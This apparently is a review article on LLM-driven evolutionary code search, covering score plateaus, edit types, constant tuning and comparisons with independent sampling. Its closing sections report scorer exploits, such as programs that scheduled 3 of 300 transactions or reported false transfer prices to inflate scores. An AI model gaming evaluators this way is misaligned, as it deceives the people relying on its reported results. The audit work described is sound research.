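| ThetaEvolve with training | 8-billion-parameter model | 33,280 | 2.63598 |

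With the smallest model, OpenEvolve generated about 2,000 times as many programs as ShinkaEvolve and still finished with a much lower score. A plateau of 1,000 proposals could therefore span one entire search but only a small part of another. CodeEvolve's results depended heavily on which language model proposed the programs. It averaged 0.77 on circle packing with Qwen3-8B, but *CodeEvolve* reports that with a 30-billion-parameter coding model it beat AlphaEvolve's value.

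The best archive size also depends on the length of the run. OpenEvolve normally keeps about 70 programs. In ThetaEvolve's tests, runs with an archive of that size improved faster at first but very little after about 20,000 programs, while runs with an archive of 10,000 kept improving. So a plateau in a long run can come from an archive that is too small, even when the model could still propose something better.

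### Training the proposer during the run

Unlike FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, ThetaEvolve can train its language model during the search. At each step, it picks 32 parent programs and has the model write 16 new programs from each. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored well compared with others from the same parent. Programs get negative scores if they are broken or copy one already in the archive.

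With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, three circle-packing runs averaged 2.35 after 200 steps of training. Three runs without training averaged 2.10 after 600 steps and three times as many programs. The 8-billion-parameter model came close to the record with or without training, which changed its average only in the fourth decimal place.

The higher scores could have come from better programs in the archive instead of a better proposer. To test this, ThetaEvolve took the small model after 150 steps of training and started a new search without training it further. This search improved faster than one with the untrained model and reached a better score. The trained model also did better on average on two tasks it had not been trained on. On another task, rewarding the model only for correctly formatted edits brought no benefit, so training did more than prevent formatting errors. These results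 suggest that training made each proposal more likely to be an improvement, although each setting had only three seeds.

TTT-Discover, which *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduced, also trains the model during the search but aims more directly at rare successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, whereas a search for a record needs only one excellent program. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes TTT-Discover's objective for a given parent program as

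(1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward of a new program, E is the average over the programs the model might write, and β controls how much the highest rewards count. As β approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average. As β grows, it approaches the highest possible reward.

Suppose one model always writes programs that score 0.6, while another writes programs that score 0.5 99% of the time and 1 the other 1%. Their average scores are 0.6 and 0.505, so ordinary training would favour the first. With β = 20, TTT-Discover's objective is 0.60 for the first and 0.77 for the second, so it rewards a model for occasional jumps even if most of its proposals get slightly worse. TTT-Discover also adapts a rule from game-playing systems to choose which earlier program to start from, balancing promising programs against those it has rarely tried.

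According to *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a TTT-Discover run has about 50 training steps with 512 attempts each, or 25,600 attempts in total. In the paper's own experiments on code generation, results were best after one or two steps of a simpler training method and got worse with further training. The paper suggests that long training helps mainly when successes are rare, as they are in the search for new records. *CURIO* (2026) describes a later system that also trains during the search and whose seven tasks include 26-circle packing.

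Training makes a constant hazard less plausible, because the model changes even while the best score stays flat. An estimate of p from the first thousand proposals may be too low for the next thousand if the model is learning useful skills, or too high if it is settling into the wrong family. Training also cannot directly reward a family that the model has never produced. The first optimizer program in a circle-packing run must still appear by chance, through a hint, or through skills the model learned from other programs. Once that program scores well, training can make similar ones more common.

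## What changes in the code when the score improves

Xing and colleagues read the programs from ten circle-packing runs and traced the decisive jump to a call to a numerical optimizer. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* and had a language model label every edit. They then reran parts of the searches to find out which gains came from luck, better constants or a new algorithm. On the mathematical tasks, they could match much of the late progress by tuning the constants of an earlier program.

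### 121 recorded runs

The dataset, EvoTrace, contains 10,672 programs with their scores, parents and prompts. The runs used four frameworks: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX. GEPA guides the model with written lessons from earlier attempts, and EvoX changes its search strategy during the run. Five models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google proposed the programs. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical, including circle packing and Heilbronn problems, and ten are programming contest problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark.

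Each EvoTrace run had 100 iterations, so none could contain a jump as late as the one on call 438 in circle packing. On the mathematical tasks, the best program typically ended with a third more lines and 70% more numerical constants than the starting program. The contest programs started large and stayed about the same size.

### Nine types of edit

Pelleriti and colleagues read samples of edits and grouped them until no new types appeared. They ended up with nine:

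| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers or settings | A new cooling rate for simulated annealing |
| Local refinement | Details of one routine | A bonus term in a scoring formula |
| Architectural change | The method of a core part | A formula instead of a search through many sizes |
| Composition | A new part joins the existing ones | An extra type of move in a search |
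| Efficiency | The same output at lower cost | A partial sort instead of a full one |
| Bug fix | A defect disappears | A check for a failed calculation |
| Pruning | A part disappears | Removal of a final optimization phase |
| Refactor | Organization, but not behaviour | A definition moves to an earlier line |
| External dependency | A library comes in or goes out | First use of the numerical library JAX |

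A DeepSeek model then labelled every edit. To check its labels, the paper's first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. The two gave the same set of labels for 74.5% of these edits. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but the edits came from only three runs, and the first author had helped to invent the categories. The researchers also report that one label, external dependency, failed, which matters because that label has the most striking result.

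### Common edits and useful edits

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but Pelleriti and colleagues used odds ratios to compare edit types and found that some others were more likely to raise the score.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The odds ratio for a label is the odds of a score gain among edits with that label divided by the odds among edits without it. If 20% of the edits without a label raise the score, a ratio of 3.58 means that edits with the label have odds of 3.58 × 0.25 = 0.895, or a probability of 47%. They are then about 2.4 times as likely to raise the score, not 3.58 times. The last column of the table also assumes this 20% rate.

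| Label | Number of edits | Odds ratio | Probability of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| External dependency | 104 | 3.58 | 47% |
| Efficiency | 464 | 1.61 | 29% |
| Architectural change | 1,075 | 1.55 | 28% |

With only 104 edits, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 2.4 to 5.3 for the first ratio.

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most score gains come from three rare types of edit, but the odds ratios contradict this if every gain counts equally. These types make up at most 16% of all edits, so even with their higher odds of improving the score, they could account for only about a quarter of the gains. They might still account for most of the total improvement if their gains are larger, but odds ratios don't measure the size of a gain.

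A program can beat a weak parent and still score far below the best, so a gain over the parent is not necessarily an improvement event. Efficiency edits were 1.49 times as common among edits that raised the best-so-far score as among all edits. The ratio was 1.34 for external dependencies and 1.32 for hyperparameter tuning. Architectural change was not among the four most overrepresented types. Tuning therefore matters more for improvement events than its absence from the table suggests.

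### Why the ratios don't show causes

Two-thirds of the edits have more than one label. In one ShinkaEvolve run, for example, an edit that raised the score by 0.991 imported JAX and a related library and replaced the whole program with a new optimizer. This edit is labeled as both an external dependency and an architectural change, and the import would not have raised the score without the new code.

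*Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) describes a related problem. When a proposal contains several edits but receives a single score, a harmful edit can go unnoticed among helpful ones or undo their benefit. The paper's system, HERO, therefore tries different combinations of the edits and keeps the best one. This comes closer to measuring an edit's effect, because it compares versions of the same program with and without that edit.

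The state of the parent can matter more than the type of edit, because any edit that turns a failed program into a working one counts as a large gain. One published example of a refactoring edit raised the score by 9,248 points, even though refactoring by definition leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. The edit moved a definition ahead of the code that uses it, so the parent probably didn't compile. A composition edit on the same contest problem gained 9,252 points, which suggests that its parent had failed too. On another problem, an efficiency edit gained about 9.2 × 10^18 points, which is close to the largest number a standard 64-bit integer can hold and looks like the result of a placeholder score for a failed parent.

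Timing could distort the ratios in a similar way. If models mostly add libraries early in a run, when many kinds of edit help, edits labeled as external dependencies will look useful even if the libraries contribute little.

Some gains also disappear on new data. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs for the contest problems on hidden tests. In nine of 30 cases, the hidden-test rating fell over the run even though the public score had risen. The hidden-test rating rose in about as many cases and stayed the same in the rest.

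### Replaying the winning prompt

If an improvement event was due to luck, the same prompt should rarely produce another program as good. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this with EvoReplay, their software for rerunning parts of a search. For each of 36 events, they sent the original prompt to a model ten more times. The replays almost always produced a working program, though rarely the same one as before. Their median score was 76% of the original program's.

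The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program isn't. However, a replay that reaches 0.76 of the new program's score can reproduce much less than 0.76 of the gain. Suppose the new program scored 1.00 and the replay 0.76. If the parent scored 0.80, the replay is worse than the parent and reproduces none of the gain. If the parent scored 0.20, the replay reproduces 70% of it.

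Both situations seem to occur in the data. For one event on the second autocorrelation constant, the replays reached 0.96 of the original score, but the researchers call the pattern "parent-revert", so the replays probably returned to the parent's level. For a circle-packing event, the replays matched the original score almost exactly, so that gain needed little luck once the search had reached the right parent and prompt.

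Record theory implies that replays would usually score lower than the original even if the proposals never improved, because nearly every new draw scores below the best of 100. The median of 0.76 therefore doesn't show whether the original scores came from luck or progress. Some of the 36 targets may not be improvements, since the names of two contain the words "neutral" and "regress". Some replays also used a different model from the original run.

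The share of replays that beat the previous best score would be more useful for forecasting, because it estimates the hazard at that point in the run. Ten replays would give only a rough estimate. If none of them succeeds, the hazard could still be as high as 26%. If the true hazard is 1 in 110, which would fit the 110-call plateau before the big jump in circle packing, all ten replays will fail 91% of the time. Replays can identify easy improvements, but measuring the chance of a rare jump would take hundreds of them.

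### The tuning gap

To find out how much of a run's progress came from better constants, Pelleriti and colleagues separated each program into its structure and its constants. They took a program from the middle of a run, kept its structure fixed and tuned its constants. They define the tuning gap as

Δ(s₀) = f_evo − f_BO(s₀)

- s₀ is the structure of the mid-run program.
- f_evo is the best score of the whole run.
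- f_BO(s₀) is the best score that tuning reaches with that structure.

If the gap is positive, the run found something that tuning the earlier program did not. Otherwise, tuning did at least as well as the rest of the search.

For each program, a language model chose up to eight constants (the median was six) and a range for each. The researchers then used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how the constants affect the score and uses it to choose the next values to try. It evaluated eight random settings first, then chose 16 more this way.

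Tuning improved 22 of 36 mid-run programs, made no difference to eight, and found only worse settings for six. Of 15 tuned programs compared with the final best score of their run, 13 matched or beat it, and the median difference was 0.025 in favour of tuning. The largest difference was on a Heilbronn problem, where the run ended at 0.521 after 100 iterations and tuning one of its programs reached 0.886.

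These results cover only late progress, because a mid-run program already contains the structure the search has found so far. They may also overstate the value of better constants. The constants can include the number of restarts or search steps, so some tuned programs may have scored higher because they searched for longer. Many of these programs also use random numbers, so the best of 24 attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if the constants make no difference. Running the unchanged program 24 times would show how large this effect is.

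### Separating structure from tuning

Later structural changes may have been useful even if the tuning gap is negative, because the later program may also have badly chosen constants. A fair comparison requires tuning both programs. The table shows three invented cases in which one program replaces another.

| Case | Old program, as written | Old program, tuned | New program, as written | New program, tuned | Visible change | Structural gain |
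|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.15 | +0.18 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Cases A and B produce the same jump in the score curve. In case A, tuning the old program would have gained only 0.02, so the jump needed a new structure. In case B, the old program could have reached 0.80 with better constants, and the new structure adds nothing. In case C, the new structure is better, but its constants are so poor that the new program scores below the old one. A search that keeps only the best program would discard the new program, and its best score would stay flat.

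Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) designed *MadEvolve*, which evolves algorithms for cosmology, to avoid case C. It tunes each new program's constants before scoring it, in most experiments by following the gradient of an error or score. Its curves therefore come closer to showing only the gains from structural changes.

One run evolved programs to recover parts of a map of the universe's matter that foreground radiation had hidden. The correlation with the true map rose from 0.743 at the start to 0.97 by generation 52, with a program that had nine tunable constants. Over the remaining 290 generations, programs with up to 64 constants raised it only to 0.973.

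In another run, the programs predicted a signal from hot gas. The correlation rose from 0.943 to 0.972 by generation 60 and stayed there until about generation 120, even though the programs' constants were tuned automatically. At generation 122 it rose to 0.977, when a program began to calculate the gas's density and temperature separately and multiply them. This change of structure seems to have ended the plateau, but some doubt remains because the gradient methods used for tuning can miss the best constants. In this run they also minimized the error on one simulation, while the score was the correlation on four others.

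### Dead branches and repeated lines

The lineage of the final best program in EvoTrace was short, with a median of six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems, so more than 90 of the roughly 100 programs in a typical run were outside it. The median run found its best program about three-quarters of the way through on the mathematical tasks and about halfway through on the contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues describe this as a sudden large gain followed by no improvement, with most of the budget spent on branches that did not lead to the best program.

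A good search can produce short lineages. If each new program picked its parent at random from all earlier programs, the hundredth program would be about five steps from the start on average. Programs on a dead branch can also help, because many systems show the model other programs besides the parent. Branches can improve while the best score stays flat. In the hot-gas run that Li and colleagues describe, 13.4% of proposals beat their parents, or about 31 in 233 generations, even though one plateau lasted around 60 generations.

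Some of the search budget goes to repeated edits. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added matched lines it had deleted earlier, typically five iterations before. In one run, the model changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back, then repeated the cycle. The paper's summary describes the repeated lines as identical, but according to its appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing, so the share of exact repeats is lower.

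The repetition rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs. This could mean the model was producing fewer new ideas, but the stock of deleted lines also grows during a run, which makes accidental matches more likely. Pelleriti and colleagues didn't find the burst of repetition they expected after each improvement event. Across 26 runs, the average change was close to zero, but some runs had large rises and others had large falls.

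The share of changed lines that only retuned numbers depended on how the model wrote its changes. On one contest problem, 20% of the changed lines repeated an earlier line with different numbers when a DeepSeek model returned a list of edits, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program. A rewrite changes many more lines, though, so the lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean less retuning.

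### Repeated mutation without selection

Selection could cause such repetition by always returning the search to the same few parents. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested what a model does without selection. They asked it to change a program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program without scoring it.

The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. For each program, the researchers recorded a skeleton, which keeps the loops and branches but replaces details such as "left" or "wall" with placeholders. Two programs with the same skeleton differ only in those details.

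In the first experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite received 50 differently worded instructions, each with three starting programs, which made 150 chains of 300 steps. It produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 87% of the chains, and the median was about ten. In most chains, it produced new programs for the first 50 to 100 steps and then mainly returned to old ones. It ended up alternating between two programs in some chains.

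For comparison, the researchers ran a classical method that replaces a random part of the program with random code. The table shows the average number of different programs and skeletons per chain, with 30 chains for each instruction.

| Instruction or method | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Include exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Make minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
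| Restructure slightly | 44 | 16 |
| Apply a small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random replacement | about 270 | about 143 |

The random method shows that the language allows far more variety than the model usually produced. When asked for exploratory changes, the model matched the random method's variety, so its narrowness wasn't a fixed limit. But the effect of an instruction was hard to predict, and similar wordings sometimes gave very different results.

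Models differed just as much. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton, whereas GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 skeletons. The researchers tested two models with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it. However, they ran each combination of model and instruction only once.

In the rare-family model, a proposer that keeps reusing the same ten skeletons has almost no chance of finding an algorithm that needs an eleventh. More variety doesn't guarantee success, though, as FunSearch's poor results with random code edits showed. Gurkan and colleagues measured only the form of programs written in one very small language. Programs with the same skeleton can behave differently, and selection might lead a model to use other skeletons.

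### Rugged landscapes

A search can also stall because of how scores are distributed among neighbouring programs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped this for six tasks and six models in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*. Their map is a graph that links each program to the programs the model produced from it. Most runs had a population of 20 and up to 2,000 evaluations.

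The researchers describe the landscapes as rugged, with many separate peaks of similar height. They found no funnel, a shape in which better programs lie closer to the best one, so that small improvements lead towards it. Without a funnel, a search can get stuck on a local peak.

The distribution of scores varied between tasks. On most of the route-planning and packing tasks, about 80% of programs scored within the best fifth of the range. On a task about driving a car up a hill, most programs did badly, a few did very well, and almost none fell in between. This pattern resembles the rare-family model. On a task to find a formula for bacterial growth, 98% of programs were far from the best.

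Liu and colleagues judged the ruggedness mainly from plots and used older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. A program counts as a peak if none of the programs the model derived from it scored higher. With only a few attempts per program, many apparent peaks may have a better neighbour that the search missed.

### Four explanations for a plateau

The evidence supports at least four reasons why a score can stay flat. Each suggests a different way to end the plateau.

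| Explanation | What should help |
|---|---|
| Good structures have poor constants | Tune programs that are already in the archive |
| The proposer keeps returning to the same structures | Change the prompt or the model |
| Better programs lie beyond worse ones | Keep some worse programs and build on them |
| A good proposal is possible but rare | Make more proposals with the same set-up |

All four are compatible with the most consistent finding, which is that models mostly vary what they already have. In EvoTrace, they changed constants more often than anything else, and in the chains without selection, they mostly varied details within a few skeletons. New algorithm families are therefore probably rare among the proposals, even when the model can write them.

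The evidence conflicts on how much a new structure matters late in a run. The tuning test by Pelleriti and colleagues suggests that better constants can often replace the later part of a search. The hot-gas run suggests the opposite, because it stalled despite automatic tuning, and so does circle packing, where no change of constants could improve the rows of equal circles. How much tuning can still help on a task probably depends on the algorithm family the run has already reached.

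The results also conflict on how often the models repeat themselves. Replays in EvoTrace almost never produced the same program twice, whereas the chains in the grid language often did. Program length may explain the difference, because programs of a hundred lines are much less likely to match than programs of one or two. Comparing the skeletons of the replayed programs would be a fairer test. It would also show whether the replays found the same algorithm again or reached a similar score with a different one.

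It is hard to tell whether a plateau is caused by a narrow proposer or a rugged landscape. In the maps by Liu and colleagues, two programs are neighbours only if the model produced one from the other, so switching models changes the landscape as well as the proposals. If a plateau ends after such a switch, either explanation could be right. A better test would be to keep the model and change only which programs the archive retains, so that the same proposer starts from different parents.

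## Evolution compared with independent sampling, and jumps that were scoring errors

A language model can write a good program without seeing any earlier one, so a jump in the best score is not necessarily due to evolution, even when the winning program has ancestors in the archive. If programs written from scratch reach the same scores with the same compute, the jumps come from the model's existing knowledge and the number of attempts, not from improvements accumulated through evolution. The archive would then not help forecast the next jump, because each new program would be independent of it.

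In 2026, several groups compared evolutionary search with independent sampling on the same budget. The difference in results was often small, though not on every task or with every model. Some of the largest jumps in score turned out to be scoring errors.

### Two baselines on nine problems

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. In independent random sampling, the model answers the same prompt repeatedly without seeing earlier programs, and the best answer counts. In sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes the first batch of programs in the same way. For each later batch, it sees a random selection of programs from the previous batch that ran without errors. Later programs can therefore build on earlier ones, but high-scoring programs are no more likely to be selected than other working programs.

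Each method had $20 per problem, a prompt with minimal expert advice, and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation constant (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation constant (higher is better) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty principle (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
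| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower is better) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangle (higher is better) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

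Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. All three methods tied on two of these problems, and on the kissing number all three stayed far below AlphaEvolve's 593. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so luck could have decided the close results. The table gives little reason to think that evolution is better than sampling, but it doesn't establish that sampling is better.

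In circle packing, independent sampling reached 2.632, well above the 2.541 of the simple grid, so some programs written from scratch almost certainly used a numerical optimizer instead of a fixed pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro could make that jump without parent programs, whereas one sequential run with Qwen3-8B needed 438 calls.

Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the uncertainty principle problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482. The researchers' change to the problem thus brought a gain nearly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, which had lowered the published value by 0.0002.

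Results in other fields were mixed. On programming contests, with 50 programs per problem, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit, while independent sampling did so on two. Showing the model earlier programs may therefore matter more when a solution has many parts to get right.

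### What a proposal costs

A fair comparison of evolution and independent sampling must account for how much computation each uses. Most studies count programs, but evolutionary prompts are longer because they include the current program and part of the archive, while a fresh sample needs only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured this difference in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

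The researchers analysed 600 runs: 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination of five tasks and three methods. The methods were OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the programs. The tasks were circle packing, the Heilbronn triangle problem, PRISM (scheduling work on servers that run language models), Cloudcast (broadcasting data at low transfer cost) and transaction scheduling. For comparison, they also sampled 8,000 programs independently for each task.

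An average proposal used 22,985 tokens with OpenEvolve, 26,992 with EvoX and 33,907 with AdaEvolve. A fresh sample used between 4,064 and 6,050, depending on the task. On average, a proposal used about 5.7 times as many tokens as a sample. Counting model calls instead of programs would barely correct for this difference, because the calls also differ in length.

On the Heilbronn task, each AdaEvolve proposal used 34,121 tokens, about eight times as many as an independent sample, which used about 4,100. A budget of 10 million tokens therefore allows about 290 proposals or 2,400 samples. A comparison at equal proposals would limit sampling to 290 attempts and leave 88% of its budget unused. AdaEvolve's best score was 32% higher than sampling's at equal proposals and 23% higher at equal tokens.

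The table gives the range of ratios across the three methods for each task. A ratio above 1 means evolution did better. The figures for transaction scheduling and Cloudcast exclude programs that exploited the scoring.

| Task | Cost of one proposal, in samples | Ratio at equal proposals | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
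| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons and was slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn task, it won by 23% to 28%.

Changing the unit from proposals to tokens matters less than the paper's title suggests. Most of evolution's margins were already small at equal proposals, with an advantage of 5% or less in 11 comparisons, and counting tokens instead lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07.

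A jump can also appear as a small percentage gain. In circle packing, the record of 2.636 is only 3.7% above the simple grid. EvoX and AdaEvolve beat sampling by about 4% on this task, so the best independently sampled program scored at most about 2.55. Doubling the samples from 4,000 to 8,000 did not improve the score. GPT-5 mini's independent samples may therefore have done no better than the grid, while evolution found an optimizer. If so, evolution made a decisive difference on this task, even though the gap in the table looks small.

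### The case for evolution

The comparison ended when the 8,000 samples ran out. Evolution had used only about a fifth of its recorded proposals by then, and its scores were still rising, while sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks. Oved and colleagues therefore call their margins lower bounds. This is less certain for Cloudcast, where the last doubling of the sample still raised sampling's best score by 3.6%, almost as much as evolution's largest lead.

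Evolution's advantage over independent sampling on a given task also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution won by 1% to 7% on circle packing and by 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn task, similar to the earlier results. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it won by an average of 30% on the other three tasks, even when both methods used the same number of tokens. On Cloudcast, evolution won by 53% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with roughly zero with GPT-5 mini.

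Oved and colleagues explain the Heilbronn results by saying that a good program can be improved through a long series of edits. The runs that Xing and colleagues recorded with Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. On the Heilbronn task, long sequential runs did much better on average than a single large batch. The batch did better on MinMaxDist, where the good construction is short. Evolution seems to help most when no single proposal is likely to reach a good solution. On such tasks, the archive is also more likely to contain information about future progress.

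### Many short runs or a few long ones

Chance also matters within evolution, since the same number of proposals can be split into many short runs or a few long ones. The companion paper *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same tasks and methods, calculates the expected best score for every combination of run length and number of runs, up to 200 iterations and 40 runs.

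The ranking of the methods changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX had the worst average score for a single run but the best score over forty, while AdaEvolve went from first to second place. A method whose runs vary widely gains more from repetition, so the method that does best in a comparison based on one run each can be the wrong choice for a user who can do forty.

The best way to divide the budget between more runs and longer runs also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The choice makes little difference in this example, however, because a single EvoX run on PRISM averaged 26.254 and the best of forty reached only 26.256. The paper leaves open how to predict the best division without first making all the runs.

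### Building on the best program without an archive

Unlike independent sampling, evolution builds on earlier programs and keeps a varied archive of them. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested a method that builds on earlier work but keeps only one program instead of an archive. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 separate edits of the current program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as high. Because a tie is enough, the program can drift between equally good versions, which OpenEvolve's grid mostly prevents.

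The researchers compared this with repeated sampling, in which the model always edits the original program. On circle packing, only variants of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. Hill Sampling also did best on the Erdős overlap problem, although repeated sampling came close on average. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, the methods did not differ significantly. Each method had three runs per task and the same number of model outputs, but not necessarily the same number of tokens.

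Hill Sampling's best circle packing took 14 rounds of 512 edits, or 7,168 programs, so its lineage has at most 14 steps. The packing beat ThetaEvolve's record by less than a hundred-millionth. Beck and colleagues also tried more elaborate searches on the Erdős problem, such as ones that used several top programs, dissimilar parents or separate subpopulations. None gave a significant advantage. They chose this problem because it takes the fewest rounds of improvement, which may also make it the problem where an archive helps least.

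Training the model during the search did not help either. Beck and colleagues used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the model's weights and shift the weights towards the changes that work best. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. TTT-Discover's objective is meant to avoid this conflict.

Something other than the search method probably caused the plateau on sums and differences of sets, since every method stopped at or below about 96% of AlphaEvolve's value. The starting program searched only whole numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets contain much larger numbers. A separate run that omitted the starting program, used another model and included a hint about the size of the numbers reached 99%. Gideoni and colleagues' independent samples had scored higher on this problem than Hill Sampling did in the main experiment, but they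 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Hill Sampling used an open model with 32 billion parameters.

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, ran a related test on a genetics problem, finding short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. The original system made an agent state a hypothesis, predict the result, write code and compare the outcome with the prediction. Smith preregistered a plan, then tested ten variants that removed or changed parts of this procedure. Seven of them failed to beat independent draws from the same model and prompt. The full system did worse than the draws while using seven to eight times as many tokens. A bare loop that showed the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt did best.

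Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what the model learned in training. The bare loop's success complicates this conclusion, because it too built on earlier work. That success and Hill Sampling suggest that showing the model a recent program can help even when the surrounding machinery does not. But on a held-out test, the best program from a loop and the best independent draw differed by less than 0.002.

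### A schedule with three transactions

Before the audit, transaction scheduling looked like evolution's greatest success. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, about five times as high as independent sampling. The task has three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score is

10⁶ / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the time the schedule takes to finish. A shorter makespan gives a higher score. EvoX's best program had a makespan of 227 and a score of 4,386. AdaEvolve's had a makespan of 46, because it scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297.

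This was a scorer exploit, a program that gets a high score without doing the intended task. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in the schedule, but not that all of them appeared. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300 transactions, AdaEvolve's ratio to independent sampling at the same number of tokens fell from 5.06 to 1.02.

A scoring error is harder to notice when it produces a small gain than when it produces a fivefold jump. OpenEvolve's best program left out only about 45 transactions and scored 4,973, which is 13% above EvoX and looks like an ordinary improvement. After the audit, OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's ratio stayed at 1.04 because its best programs had scheduled every transaction, and EvoX moved from last place to first.

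The exploit also distorted conclusions about how long to run the search. *Evolution or Illusion?* concludes that AdaEvolve did best on this task with runs of 40 iterations and that longer runs were a waste. But the exploit appeared early and no legitimate program could outscore it, so longer runs could not raise the best score. The exploit also affected the average score for a single run, which was 4,766 for AdaEvolve and 4,255 for EvoX. One exploiting run among forty raises the average by about 420 points, which is most of AdaEvolve's 511-point lead.

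### Why the highest score favours exploits

Suppose 5% of runs find an exploit, as two of AdaEvolve's 40 did. The chance of reporting a false record is then 5% for a single run, 14% for the best of three, and 87% for the best of 40. Most runs still don't find an exploit, but one that does can set the maximum score.

Valid solutions also have a maximum score, which exploits can exceed. No schedule can finish 300 transactions in less time than they need, so valid scores cluster near that limit. Once a search gets close to it, further valid improvements are small, and a large jump is increasingly likely to be an error. Better search makes this problem worse because it explores more programs and finds rare ones more reliably.

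Evolution also spreads exploits, because a program that gets a high score by using one becomes a parent. In the worst run on transaction scheduling, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the exploit's score. The archive's scores and family tree alone would make this look like a successful new family of algorithms spreading through the population.

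### How an audit finds them

Re-running a program and inspecting its output can reveal what the score leaves out. For each run of the search, Oved and colleagues went through the programs in order and kept the best one that passed a direct check, such as whether it placed every transaction. They re-ran a program only if its score beat that of the best valid program so far, so each search needed about six re-runs instead of 200. They applied the same checks to the independent samples.

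The table lists what the evaluators accepted and how many runs ended with such a program as their best.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | A false transfer price | 2 of 113 | EvoX's ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
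| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | Excluded before the comparison |
| Circle packing and Heilbronn | No exploit found | 0 of 120 each | None |

Re-running a program does not always reveal a scoring error. Cloudcast's evaluator calculated the cost from prices in the program's own output, so a program with false prices got the same low cost every time. The researchers found the error only by comparing the program's data with the real network. Since this program had the highest score of any EvoX run on Cloudcast, EvoX's first place over forty runs may be partly due to the error.

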